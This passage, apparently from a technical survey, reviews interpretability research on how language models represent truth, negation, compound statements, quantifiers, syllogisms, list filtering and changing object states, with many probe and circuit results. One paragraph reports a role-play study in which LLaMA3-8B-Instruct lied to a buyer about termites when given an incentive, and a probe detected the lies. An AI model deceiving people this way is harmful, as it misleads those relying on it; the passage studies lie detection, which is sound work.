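A new statement counts as true if its activation, measured from the overall average, points in the direction of $\theta$. To test whether the model uses this direction, Marks and Tegmark took $\theta$ from statements about cities, some with "not", and applied it to statements about Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding $\theta$ moved the model's true-or-false output for false statements 85 percent of the way to its output for true ones, and subtracting it moved the output for true statements 97 percent of the way to that for false ones. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely endings of nonfactual text also had large effects (70 and 54 percent, respectively), so some of the effect may come from how expected a statement is.

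### Why a probe can invert on "not"

"Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or that it isn't. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe that had learned association instead of truth would be right about the affirmative statements and wrong about the negated ones.

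Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a model of this failure with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, added a version of each with "not", and read the final token at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

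$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and polarity. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ agrees with it on affirmative statements, but on negated ones it points towards the false statements.

As an example with invented numbers, let $\mu$ be zero, $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction from false to true among them, which is $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$.

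| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both negated statements wrong. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

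$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

so it inverts whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, performs at chance when they are equally long, and works when $t_G$ is longer. Training on both polarities lets a probe find $t_G$ itself.

Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions on topics they had not used to fit them. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was close to 1 for most affirmative and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Results were similar in five other models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

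The AUROC measures only how statements are ranked, so it can hide errors that would matter in a readout. The classifier Bürger and colleagues built from these directions mislabelled about 200 of the 1,496 affirmative statements about cities, all of them false statements labelled true. The AUROC along $t_G$ was still 1.0, because the direction carried over to the new topic even though the threshold did not.

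### Differences between layers and models

The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_P$ explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10 percent. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular, this makes $t_P$ about twice as long as $t_G$, as in the example above. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated.

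The formula then predicts that performance on negated statements will be inverted in the early layers, at chance around layer 12 and good later. The probes followed this pattern. Those trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, they worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

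Models also differ. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model (base and chat or instruct versions) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, both versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
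| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The criterion is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would count as a success. They also read only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they chose the layer where the two directions are about equally strong. A later layer might have given a better result. Their control with random weights is more convincing. On affirmative statements about animals, the AUROC was 1.0 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random ones, so the probes depend on something the model learned.

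A model may answer wrongly about a negated statement even when a probe can decode the statement's truth from its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether statements were true, and read their activations two thirds of the way through each network. Probes trained on negated statements decoded their truth at or near ceiling in every model. Yet several models answered questions about these statements poorly, and post-training fixed this.

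### What wording alone can predict

A probe's accuracy means little if a classifier that never sees the model could do as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the accuracy of such a classifier a floor. To compute it for truth probes, Garg trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the statements, using the same labels as the activation probes. The ceiling is the accuracy possible with all the information in the input, here taken to be 1, and the difference between floor and ceiling is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

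$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the floor was 0.99. A classifier can learn from the number words which statements are likely to be true, so a probe trained and tested on these statements shows little about the model. Transfer from one dataset to another is a better test because the clues in the wording usually don't carry over. The table compares Garg's floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for LLaMA-2.

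| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" only | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the probes recover (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94 percent, of the headroom. The second row is the best evidence for a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, because the probes are almost always right about negated translations, where the wording doesn't help and the more probable statements tend to be false.

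Both floors in the last two rows are below chance because the clues reverse between training and testing. If a classifier learns that a large number before "is larger than" makes a statement true, the same clue gives the wrong answer for "is smaller than". For cities, a classifier that has memorised "Paris" with "France" as true is tested on the same pair with "not" and the opposite label. Garg does not calculate a normalised score for these rows because it makes little sense to measure headroom from a floor below chance.

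The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is almost as low as the wording classifier's, as one would expect if the probe had learned something like "the first number is larger". The 70B probe avoids this inversion but does little better than guessing. On negated cities, the larger model does worse than the smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy simply improving with scale. In these four comparisons, only the probes trained on opposites, such as affirmative and negated statements, transferred reliably.

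### "And", "or" and counting

Bürger and colleagues also tested compound statements of the form "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …". Directions learned from single affirmative and negated statements separated true compounds from false ones, and adding compounds to the training data improved the results only slightly. Bao and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, although it was clearly better for "and" than for "or" on three of the six topics.

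A good AUROC on these compounds does not require the model to apply the operator. Suppose an activation encodes only how many of the two parts are true:

| True parts | "p and q" | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 0 | false | false |

Within each column, every true compound has more true parts than any false one. The number of true parts would therefore give a perfect AUROC for both "and" and "or", even if the model had ignored which word was there. A probe that read only the second part would also do well on "and". In these datasets, each part of a conjunction is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so that half of the conjunctions are true, and this probe would have an AUROC of 0.79.

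Accuracy at a shared threshold is a stricter test, because a compound with only one true part must score below the threshold if it uses "and" but above it if it uses "or". Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which learned its threshold from single statements, was more accurate on compounds than ordinary logistic regression. The most direct test would use minimal pairs such as "Paris is in France and Berlin is in Spain" and the same sentence with "or".

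Probes do much worse on counting than on "and". In one task, Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained and tested on lists of two cities had an AUROC close to 1.0, but this version needs no real counting, since the model only has to check that both cities are in the country. With three cities, the AUROC fell to around 0.8, and longer lists made little further difference. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

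Arithmetic showed a similar limit. A probe trained on equations with one operation ("37 + 15 = 52") transferred well to statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. It did much worse on equations with two operations, and a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder equations are also longer. Poulis and colleagues read only the last token and did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so the models may not have computed whether the statements were true, or they may have encoded it in a form or place that the probes missed.

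### Checking what a text says

One could use a truth probe as a readout by giving the model a text about Greg, adding "Greg is not a nurse", and reading the activation at the final full stop. The model then has to check the sentence against the text. Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained only on facts about the world transfer to this kind of task, using Llama-3.1-8B with questions about a passage and summaries of news articles. The probes worked on both, and usually did better when the prompt included examples. But the passages mostly concern the real world, so the model may have been able to answer some questions without them.

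The role-playing scenarios used by Bürger and colleagues are closer to what a readout needs. In one, the prompt says that a house has termites, and a buyer asks the estate agent selling it about pests. The house doesn't exist, so whether the agent's reply is true depends on the prompt. Their classifier, trained on simple facts, correctly labelled 94 percent of 104 replies by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. The model lied mostly when the prompt gave it an incentive to, so a classifier could do well by detecting the incentive rather than the lie. Only six replies were honest despite an incentive to lie, and the classifier labelled 82 percent of those correctly on average.

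These tests have two labels, true and false, so a probe with one threshold could not detect when a text leaves a proposition open. Detecting this would require a third label and training texts in which the proposition is neither stated nor ruled out.

The instructions around the sentence also affect the probe. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the two formats gave nearly perpendicular truth directions, although different wordings of the question gave similar ones. Asking the question also helped some probes transfer. The average AUROC for probes trained on two-operation arithmetic and tested on city facts rose to 0.96. But the probe then reads an activation where the model is preparing its answer, so it may pick up the biases that a readout is supposed to avoid.

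Even without a question, the model processes the candidate before the probe reads anything. A correct verdict therefore shows that the model can evaluate the proposition once it is stated, but not that the model represented it while processing the original text. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem by embedding the candidate separately from the text.

### The verdict and its parts

A truth probe gives one label for a whole sentence. If it labels "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" as false, Greg may have a different job, Laura may, or both may. The person who wrote the sentence supplied the names, the jobs and the word "and". Success on "p and q" or "not p" is therefore evidence that the model evaluates the compound, at least well enough to rank true cases above false ones, but not that a readout could recover *p*, *q* and the operator separately.

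Supplying "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist" separately would identify the false part, but would require two new runs of the model. To show that the parts are readable from the compound itself, a probe would have to determine which part is false from the compound's final activation. Another would have to distinguish "and" from "or", and both would have to work on new sentences. Bürger and colleagues found a hint of additional structure. After they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a direction trained on single statements about cities no longer transferred to other topics, but adding conjunctions to the training data restored transfer to compounds. It is unclear what this remaining signal encodes.

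In the equation, the product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it gives the truth value of the statement without its "not". The direction $t_P$ could therefore encode the truth of the denied proposition, while $t_G$ encodes the truth of the whole statement. But $\tau p$ is also $+1$ whenever the city and the country are closely associated, so $t_P$ could encode that association instead, and these data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Texts that assign people arbitrary jobs could distinguish them, because "Greg" and "nurse" would have no association before the model reads the text.

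## Quantifiers: all, some, none and most

"Every nurse lives in Peru" looks like "Greg lives in Peru", but "every nurse" does not refer to a person. The standard analysis in formal semantics, which Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper published in 1981, treats a quantifier as a relation between two sets. *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025) uses this analysis to compare models with people.

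Let $A$ be the set of nurses and $B$ the set of people who live in Peru. Suppose the nurses are Greg, Laura and Kevin, and the people in Peru are Greg, Laura and Alice, who is a physicist. Then two of the three nurses are in both sets.

| Sentence | True if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Every nurse lives in Peru. | $A \subseteq B$ | false, because of Kevin |
| Some nurse lives in Peru. | $A \cap B \neq \emptyset$ | true |
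| No nurse lives in Peru. | $A \cap B = \emptyset$ | false |
| Most nurses live in Peru. | $\lvert A \cap B \rvert > \lvert A \setminus B \rvert$ | true, since 2 > 1 |

Alice doesn't affect the truth of any of the four sentences, but she can matter when the two sets are swapped. If Kevin moved to Peru, "Every nurse lives in Peru" would become true, but "Everyone in Peru is a nurse" would still be false because of Alice. A readout of "every" or "most" must therefore identify which set comes first, much as it must tell agent from patient. "Some" and "no" are symmetric, so the order of the sets doesn't matter for them.

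### What a list of named facts leaves out

The lookup algorithm of Feng and colleagues returns nothing for "Every nurse lives in Peru" because the sentence has no name to attach an attribute to. A name elsewhere in the text can make the output worse. In "Laura is a physicist. Every nurse lives in Peru.", Laura is the only candidate for every attribute. If the probes detect all three attributes, the algorithm will return that Laura is a physicist, is a nurse, and lives in Peru, although the text supports only the first.

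A readout built on names can handle a quantified sentence by replacing it with facts about individuals. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes this step, called grounding, for a logical language in which each rule ranges over a declared list of entities. If the list contains Jack and Jill, the rule that men are mortal becomes "if Jack is a man, Jack is mortal" and the same for Jill, and no quantifier remains. For our sentence, a readout with a list of the nurses could return LivesIn(Greg, Peru), LivesIn(Laura, Peru) and LivesIn(Kevin, Peru).

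This requires a complete list of nurses, which ordinary texts rarely give. Treating the nurses named in a text as the only ones would be another closed-world assumption. Grounding also removes the difference between a rule and a coincidence. The same three facts would follow from a text that lists where each nurse lives, without a general statement about nurses. If the hospital then hires a fourth nurse, only the rule implies where that nurse lives.

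"Some nurse lives in Peru" is harder to ground because it doesn't specify which nurse. It corresponds to "Greg lives in Peru, or Laura does, or Kevin does", and returning any one of these would add information that isn't in the sentence. A readout could introduce a placeholder, $c$, and return Nurse($c$) and LivesIn($c$, Peru), as long as it left open whether $c$ is Greg.

First-order logic cannot express "most". It has "every", "some", "not", "and" and "or", but no way to compare the sizes of two sets. For example, one hospital might have four nurses who live in Peru and three who live elsewhere, and another might have three in Peru and four elsewhere. "Most of the nurses live in Peru" is true only of the first. But any formula with three nested quantifiers can refer to at most three nurses at once, and any three from one hospital can be matched with three from the other who live in the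 same places, so the formula has the same truth value for both. A formula with more quantifiers fails in the same way on larger hospitals.

For a known list, one can still spell out "most" case by case. "Most of the three nurses live in Peru" means that both nurses in at least one of the three possible pairs live there. With 20 nurses, one would have to list all 167,960 groups of 11, so it would be better for an open-vocabulary readout to include "most" as a separate quantifier.

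### Scope: "Every nurse visited a clinic"

"Every nurse visited a clinic" has two readings. On the surface-scope reading, each nurse may have gone to a different clinic:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Nurse}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\mathrm{Clinic}(y) \wedge \mathrm{Visited}(x,y)))$$

On the inverse-scope reading, they all went to the same one:

$$\exists y\,(\mathrm{Clinic}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\mathrm{Nurse}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Visited}(x,y)))$$

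Here $\forall x$ means "for every $x$" and $\exists y$ means "there is a $y$". If Greg and Kevin visited North Clinic and Laura visited South Clinic, only the surface-scope reading is true. If all three visited North Clinic, both readings are true.

The difference can matter a great deal in an instruction. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives an example with two readings. Either each rover can guarantee to stay out of some hazardous area, possibly a different one for each, or there is a single hazardous area that all the rovers can guarantee to avoid.

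The two readings also require different kinds of binding. With inverse scope, "a clinic" introduces one clinic, $c$, and a model could give it a single label, as it does for a named entity. With surface scope, the clinic depends on the nurse, so the readout needs something like Visited($x$, $f(x)$), where $f$ assigns a clinic to each nurse. A single binding vector for "clinic" cannot express that dependence.

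*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) studied scope through models' behaviour, and no published experiment appears to have read it from activations. One could test whether activations encode scope by placing "There is only one clinic in town" or "Each nurse has a different clinic" before an ambiguous sentence about nurses and a clinic. The context must come first so that the activation at "clinic" in the ambiguous sentence can reflect it.

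### Quantified statements inside models

There is little mechanistic evidence on quantifiers. No study seems to have recovered the quantifier, both sets and the scope of a sentence such as "Every nurse lives in Peru" from the activations. The closest result concerns only the quantifier.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, compared "all", "some" and generics. A generic, such as "Bears are daxable", makes a general claim without a quantifier. Generics vary widely in how many exceptions they allow. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples "Squares have four sides", which is true of all squares, "Birds fly", which is true of most birds, and "Pit bulls attack children", which is true of only a few pit bulls. A readout therefore cannot simply translate a generic as "every" or "most".

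The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts both images and text, on sentences with invented properties. To separate meaning from wording, they expressed each kind of claim in two ways:

| Kind of claim | Wordings |
|---|---|
| Universal | All bears are daxable. Every bear is daxable. |
| Indefinite | Some bears are daxable. Certain bears are daxable. |
| Generic | Bears are daxable. A bear is daxable. |

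They took the activation at the last token of each sentence, using 250 sentences for each wording, and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the early layers, the groups overlapped. From about layer 13 of 36, sentences with similar meanings moved closer together, and the three kinds of claim were most clearly separated at layer 18. "Every bear is" ended up nearer to "All bears are" than to "A bear is", even though "Every bear is" and "A bear is" are both singular.

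This suggests that a probe in the middle layers could detect the type of quantifier. But "all" and "every" also occur in similar contexts, so the grouping could partly reflect associations between those words. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and the plots do not show whether the model also encodes which set is $A$ and which is $B$.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on universal statements. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small and small DeepSeek and Gemma models to answer questions about short sets of rules. In "All blue things are nice", they replaced the activation at "nice" with the activation at "great" from another text, then asked whether all blue things were great. The answer matched the replacement in at least about 40 percent of cases at every layer. With "if … then" rules, the rate in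 GPT-2 fell from about 50 percent to about 5 percent by layer 6.

Chauhan and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the models keep returning to a universal statement throughout their layers. But the flat 40 percent seems unlikely to be an effect of the replacement. In the final layer, no attention step remains to carry a change at "nice" to the token where the model answers, so a match there should mostly reflect the answer the model would have given without the replacement. Chauhan and colleagues also say it is hard to tell whether their results concern reasoning or the processing of tokens in general.

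### Syllogism circuits

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two quantified premises. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the set of components, or circuit, that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as right if it gave "C" a higher probability than "B".

To find the circuit, they replaced the second "B" with an unused letter, which breaks the argument, and then restored individual activations from the intact prompt to see which ones brought the correct preference back. The process has four parts:

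1. Early heads copy the pattern of the first premise and promote "B".
2. Other heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this to suppress "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt.

Removing the circuit's heads lowered performance, and keeping only those heads restored it. The circuit also worked when "All … are" became "Each … is". The researchers then tested all 15 syllogisms that are valid whatever the sets contain. The table groups them by whether they contain a negative statement ("no" or "some … not").

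| Forms | Accuracy | Circuit sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Four affirmative forms, including the original | 67–84% | yes |
| A fifth affirmative form | 43% | yes, but the model preferred the wrong term on average |
| Ten forms with a negative statement | 4–59% | no |

The circuit therefore transferred from "all" to some arguments that combine "all" and "some", but not to negative arguments. This transfer is weak evidence that the circuit represents quantifiers, because the prompt already supplies the conclusion's quantifier. The model only has to choose a letter, and suppressing the repeated one gives the right answer. The same strategy would complete "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with "C", although that argument is invalid. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the mechanism differs from applying abstract rules of inference.

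Similar patterns appeared in Llama-3.2-1B and the two larger Pythia models tested, and a variant appeared in two small Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit was not sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All people are blond". This suggests that attention heads carrying world knowledge interfered.

More recent work on larger models has examined other parts of reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied all 64 combinations of premises in Qwen and Gemma models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found a direction that controls whether a model calls an argument valid. It closely resembled the direction for whether a statement is true, and adding either direction could change the judgement associated with the other. Like a truth probe on a conjunction, the validity direction shows how the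 model judges the whole but not how it encodes the parts. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, traced the heads that select facts and rules during written deductions, but their rules connect single letters and contain no quantifiers.

### Selecting, checking and counting

Another way to study quantifiers is to give a model a list and ask about it. To evaluate "some nurse lives in Peru", one could filter the list for nurses who live there and check whether any remain. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that do this filtering in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also reported results for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

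An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. When the Llama model must find the fruit in a list, the query vectors of certain heads at the end of the prompt encode "is a fruit". The researchers copied these queries into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model then favoured the fruit in the new list in 86 percent of cases. Heads found with object categories worked almost as well for people's professions (84 percent), less well for nationalities (50 percent), and hardly at all for rhymes (4 percent).

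Disabling the heads identified for each task had very different effects, although checking and counting might be expected to build on this selection step. The researchers used only examples that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Task | Accuracy after disabling the heads |
|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 22.5% |
| Count the matching items | 89.8% |
| Check whether any item matches | 98.6% |

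The task closest to "some", checking whether any item matches, barely depended on these heads. The model must be able to do it another way, which the study did not identify.

It also matters whether the question comes before or after the list. If it comes before, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in that item's activations. Sharma and colleagues showed this by transplanting activations so that an unrelated item carried the stored result for a match. The model selected that item when the question came first, but the transplant had little effect when the question came last.

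A model can evaluate "every" with one bit of memory, however long the list. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes a procedure for "all numbers so far are positive" in which the answer starts as "true" and changes permanently to "false" at the first negative number. Evaluating "most" requires keeping a running difference between the number of matches and non-matches, which can grow without limit.

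Language models encode counts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) read a count from every depth of six open-weight models, although the readout from the last layer worsened as the count rose. When the experimenters replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from another list, the model sometimes continued counting from the other list's total. The new count was exactly right in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b.

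If a model writes out the matching items before answering, the information it needs may be in the text it has written. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that removing the representations of the original records at the final step did not affect accuracy, while removing those of the written trace reduced it from 97 to 1 percent in a Qwen model and from 70 to 15 percent in a Gemma model. A readout applied only to the original text would miss a count held in the trace.

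These experiments show how a model works out an answer from a list. The sentence "Most nurses live in Peru" gives no list or counts, so the model has to encode the claim in some other form. When Montero and colleagues asked people to choose a quantifier for pictures of squares and circles, they most typically used "most" when they judged the share of squares to be 91 to 100 percent. For o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, the typical share was between 51 and 70 percent. This behaviour does not reveal how the models encode "most", because they could encode it as "more than half", or encode it as people do and choose their words differently.

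### Separating a stored rule from stored instances

One can test whether a model stores "Every nurse lives in Peru" as a rule by introducing a new nurse afterwards. Each text below begins with "Greg, Laura and Kevin are nurses."

| Next sentence | Newcomer | Does the text imply that Alice lives in Peru? |
|---|---|---|
| Every nurse lives in Peru. | Alice is a nurse. | yes |
| Every nurse lives in Peru. | Alice is a physicist. | no |
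| These three nurses live in Peru. | Alice is a nurse. | no |
| These three nurses live in Peru. | Alice is a physicist. | no |

The text must mention several nurses because, as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) points out, a universal rule that applies to only one entity reduces to a fact about that entity.

Before asking any question, the experimenter reads the full stop after Alice's sentence with a probe trained on texts that state where people live. Let $s$ be the probe's score for Peru. The quantity of interest is

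$$D = (s_{\text{rule, nurse}} - s_{\text{rule, physicist}}) - (s_{\text{list, nurse}} - s_{\text{list, physicist}})$$

Each bracket removes the effect of merely mentioning Peru. Subtracting the second bracket removes any tendency to guess that a fourth nurse lives where the other three do. If $D$ is clearly positive, the model applied the rule to Alice as soon as the text stated her job.

If $D$ is near zero but the model later answers "Peru" when asked where Alice lives, it may have kept the rule and applied it only to answer the question. One could test this by replacing the activations of the rule sentence with those from a text that has "Italy" instead, keeping the activations of Alice's sentence fixed. If the answer changes to "Italy", the model was still using the rule sentence. If the model cannot answer the question, the test gives no evidence of a stored rule.

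A further intervention could separate whether the rule applies to Alice from what it says about her. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave two Gemma-3 models and Qwen3-8B rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In a band of middle layers, copying in an activation from a prompt where the number failed the condition almost always changed the answer, but copying one from a prompt that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost never did. These layers therefore represented whether the condition held, separately from which word to output.

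The equivalent rule here is "Every nurse lives in Peru, and everyone else lives in Italy." The experimenter would change Alice's job in one source text and swap the countries in another. The original prompts also contained eight worked examples, so the models could have learned the rule from those. A test of a stored rule would have to omit these examples.

A model could succeed with Alice and still be following a rule narrower than "every". Barman and colleagues apply the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that any finite set of correct uses fits more than one rule. A model might extend the fact to one newcomer but fail to apply it after ten, or after a long digression. The experiment should therefore vary the number of new nurses and their distance from the rule, and check whether $D$ stays positive.

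## Time: changed states, tense and the order of events

"Greg used to be a nurse" puts a fact in the past and normally also conveys that it no longer holds. "Greg was a nurse" does only the first, since Greg may still be a nurse. To deal with time, a readout has to track what holds now after a series of changes, whether a sentence is about the past, present or future, and which event came before which. A text can require any one of these without the others:

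| To track | Text | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|
| What holds now | Greg is a nurse. He retrains and becomes a physicist. | WorksAs(Greg, physicist), and no longer WorksAs(Greg, nurse) |
| Tense | Greg was a nurse. | in the past: WorksAs(Greg, nurse), with the present left open |
| Order of events | Greg moved to Peru after he trained Laura. | the training came before the move |

"Greg used to be a nurse" involves the first two.

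### Objects in boxes

The most detailed evidence on changed states comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which studied three open-weight models without training them for the task. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 starts with a peach, and the text then says that a watch is added and an apple is moved there from Box 0, the model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that if no operation involves the box, a model can give the right answer by copying from the initial description.

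A model could solve the task by keeping a list of where everything is and updating it after each operation. It could also wait for a query about a particular box and then collect the information about that box. To distinguish these strategies, the researchers used two sets of probes, both reading the activation at the final "the". The global probes are the 100 location probes mentioned earlier, one per object, trained to predict which box the object is in, if any. The 100 local probes were trained to predict only whether each object is in the queried box.

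In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes were less than 30 percent accurate on objects that the text mentions, where guessing gives about 12 percent. The local probes were nearly 90 percent accurate, where guessing gives 50 percent. The global probes achieved at most a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, and the local probes about four fifths. Probes for whether the text mentions an object at all were accurate, so the activation contained some information about the other objects, but this information was not organised by box.

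By the final "the", the model has processed the question, so it might have encoded a full list earlier and then dropped it. The researchers checked the full stop after the last operation, before the question, and got worse results. They also tried and failed to decode a box's updated contents from the phrase that changes them.

Probes for a box's earlier contents did best in about the same layers as probes for its final contents, and were less accurate. If the model processed the operations one after another in successive layers at the last token, the earlier contents should be decodable in earlier layers than the final contents. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once it knows which box the question is about.

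### Putting, removing and moving

Putting an object into a box doesn't require the model to update anything. CodeLlama-13B can treat the new object as one more item bound to that box, and it retrieves the object in four steps:

1. In early layers, attention heads at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1" collect the position of "watch" in the text.
2. In middle layers, heads at the box number in the final sentence look back to the earlier mention of Box 1 and pick up this position.
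3. Heads at the last token copy the position from there.
4. Heads in later layers attend to the object at that position and raise its score.

The model retrieves objects from the initial description in much the same way. It uses largely different heads for the first two steps, but the same subspace carries the positions in both cases.

Removal is harder to explain, because the model has to avoid naming an object that is still in the text. The researchers compared each object's score with and without the removal phrase. The phrase raised the scores of most mentioned objects, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, though by less, when the phrase removed it from a box the question did not ask about.

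The researchers trained 700 probes, one for each combination of an object and a box, to find where the model records a removal. Each probe classified the object as in the box, removed from it, or neither. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes worked at both "jar" and the box number, most clearly around layers 5 to 10. The researchers call this signal a remove tag. When they erased it at "jar" in an early layer, the model often named the jar again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect.

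The model's tag therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying the box. To represent a move, the model combines both mechanisms, tagging the object as removed and binding it to its new box. Like the suppression of negated concepts, the tag makes a word less likely as an answer but doesn't encode what is true instead.

### Failures that the tag predicts

Each kind of object occurs only once in the original texts, so suppressing a removed object everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers wrote three kinds of text where this would give a wrong answer, with 300 examples of each, and measured how often the models wrongly left out the object.

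| Shortened example | Object to name | CodeLlama-13B leaves it out | Llama-3.1-70B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the | hat | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the | pill | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1. Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains the | peach | 62% | 1% |

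Erasing the tag in the best single layer fixed 59 to 74 percent of the failures of the first two kinds, but only 24 percent of CodeLlama-13B's failures of the third kind. The researchers suggest that in the third kind the model must also work out that the peach came back after it was removed, which erasing the tag cannot help with.

The second row is the strongest evidence for a tag that doesn't depend on the box. The first row is weaker evidence because its instruction makes no sense as written, and a model might reasonably treat "Box 0" as a slip for "Box 3". Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails on the third kind of text, so it must somehow override the tag or take the order of operations into account.

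If jobs work the same way, the text "Greg and Kevin are nurses. Greg quits nursing." could make a model less likely to output that Kevin is a nurse. A readout that relied on the same tag would then no longer show that Kevin is a nurse, even though only Greg quit.

### Do models keep a running world state?

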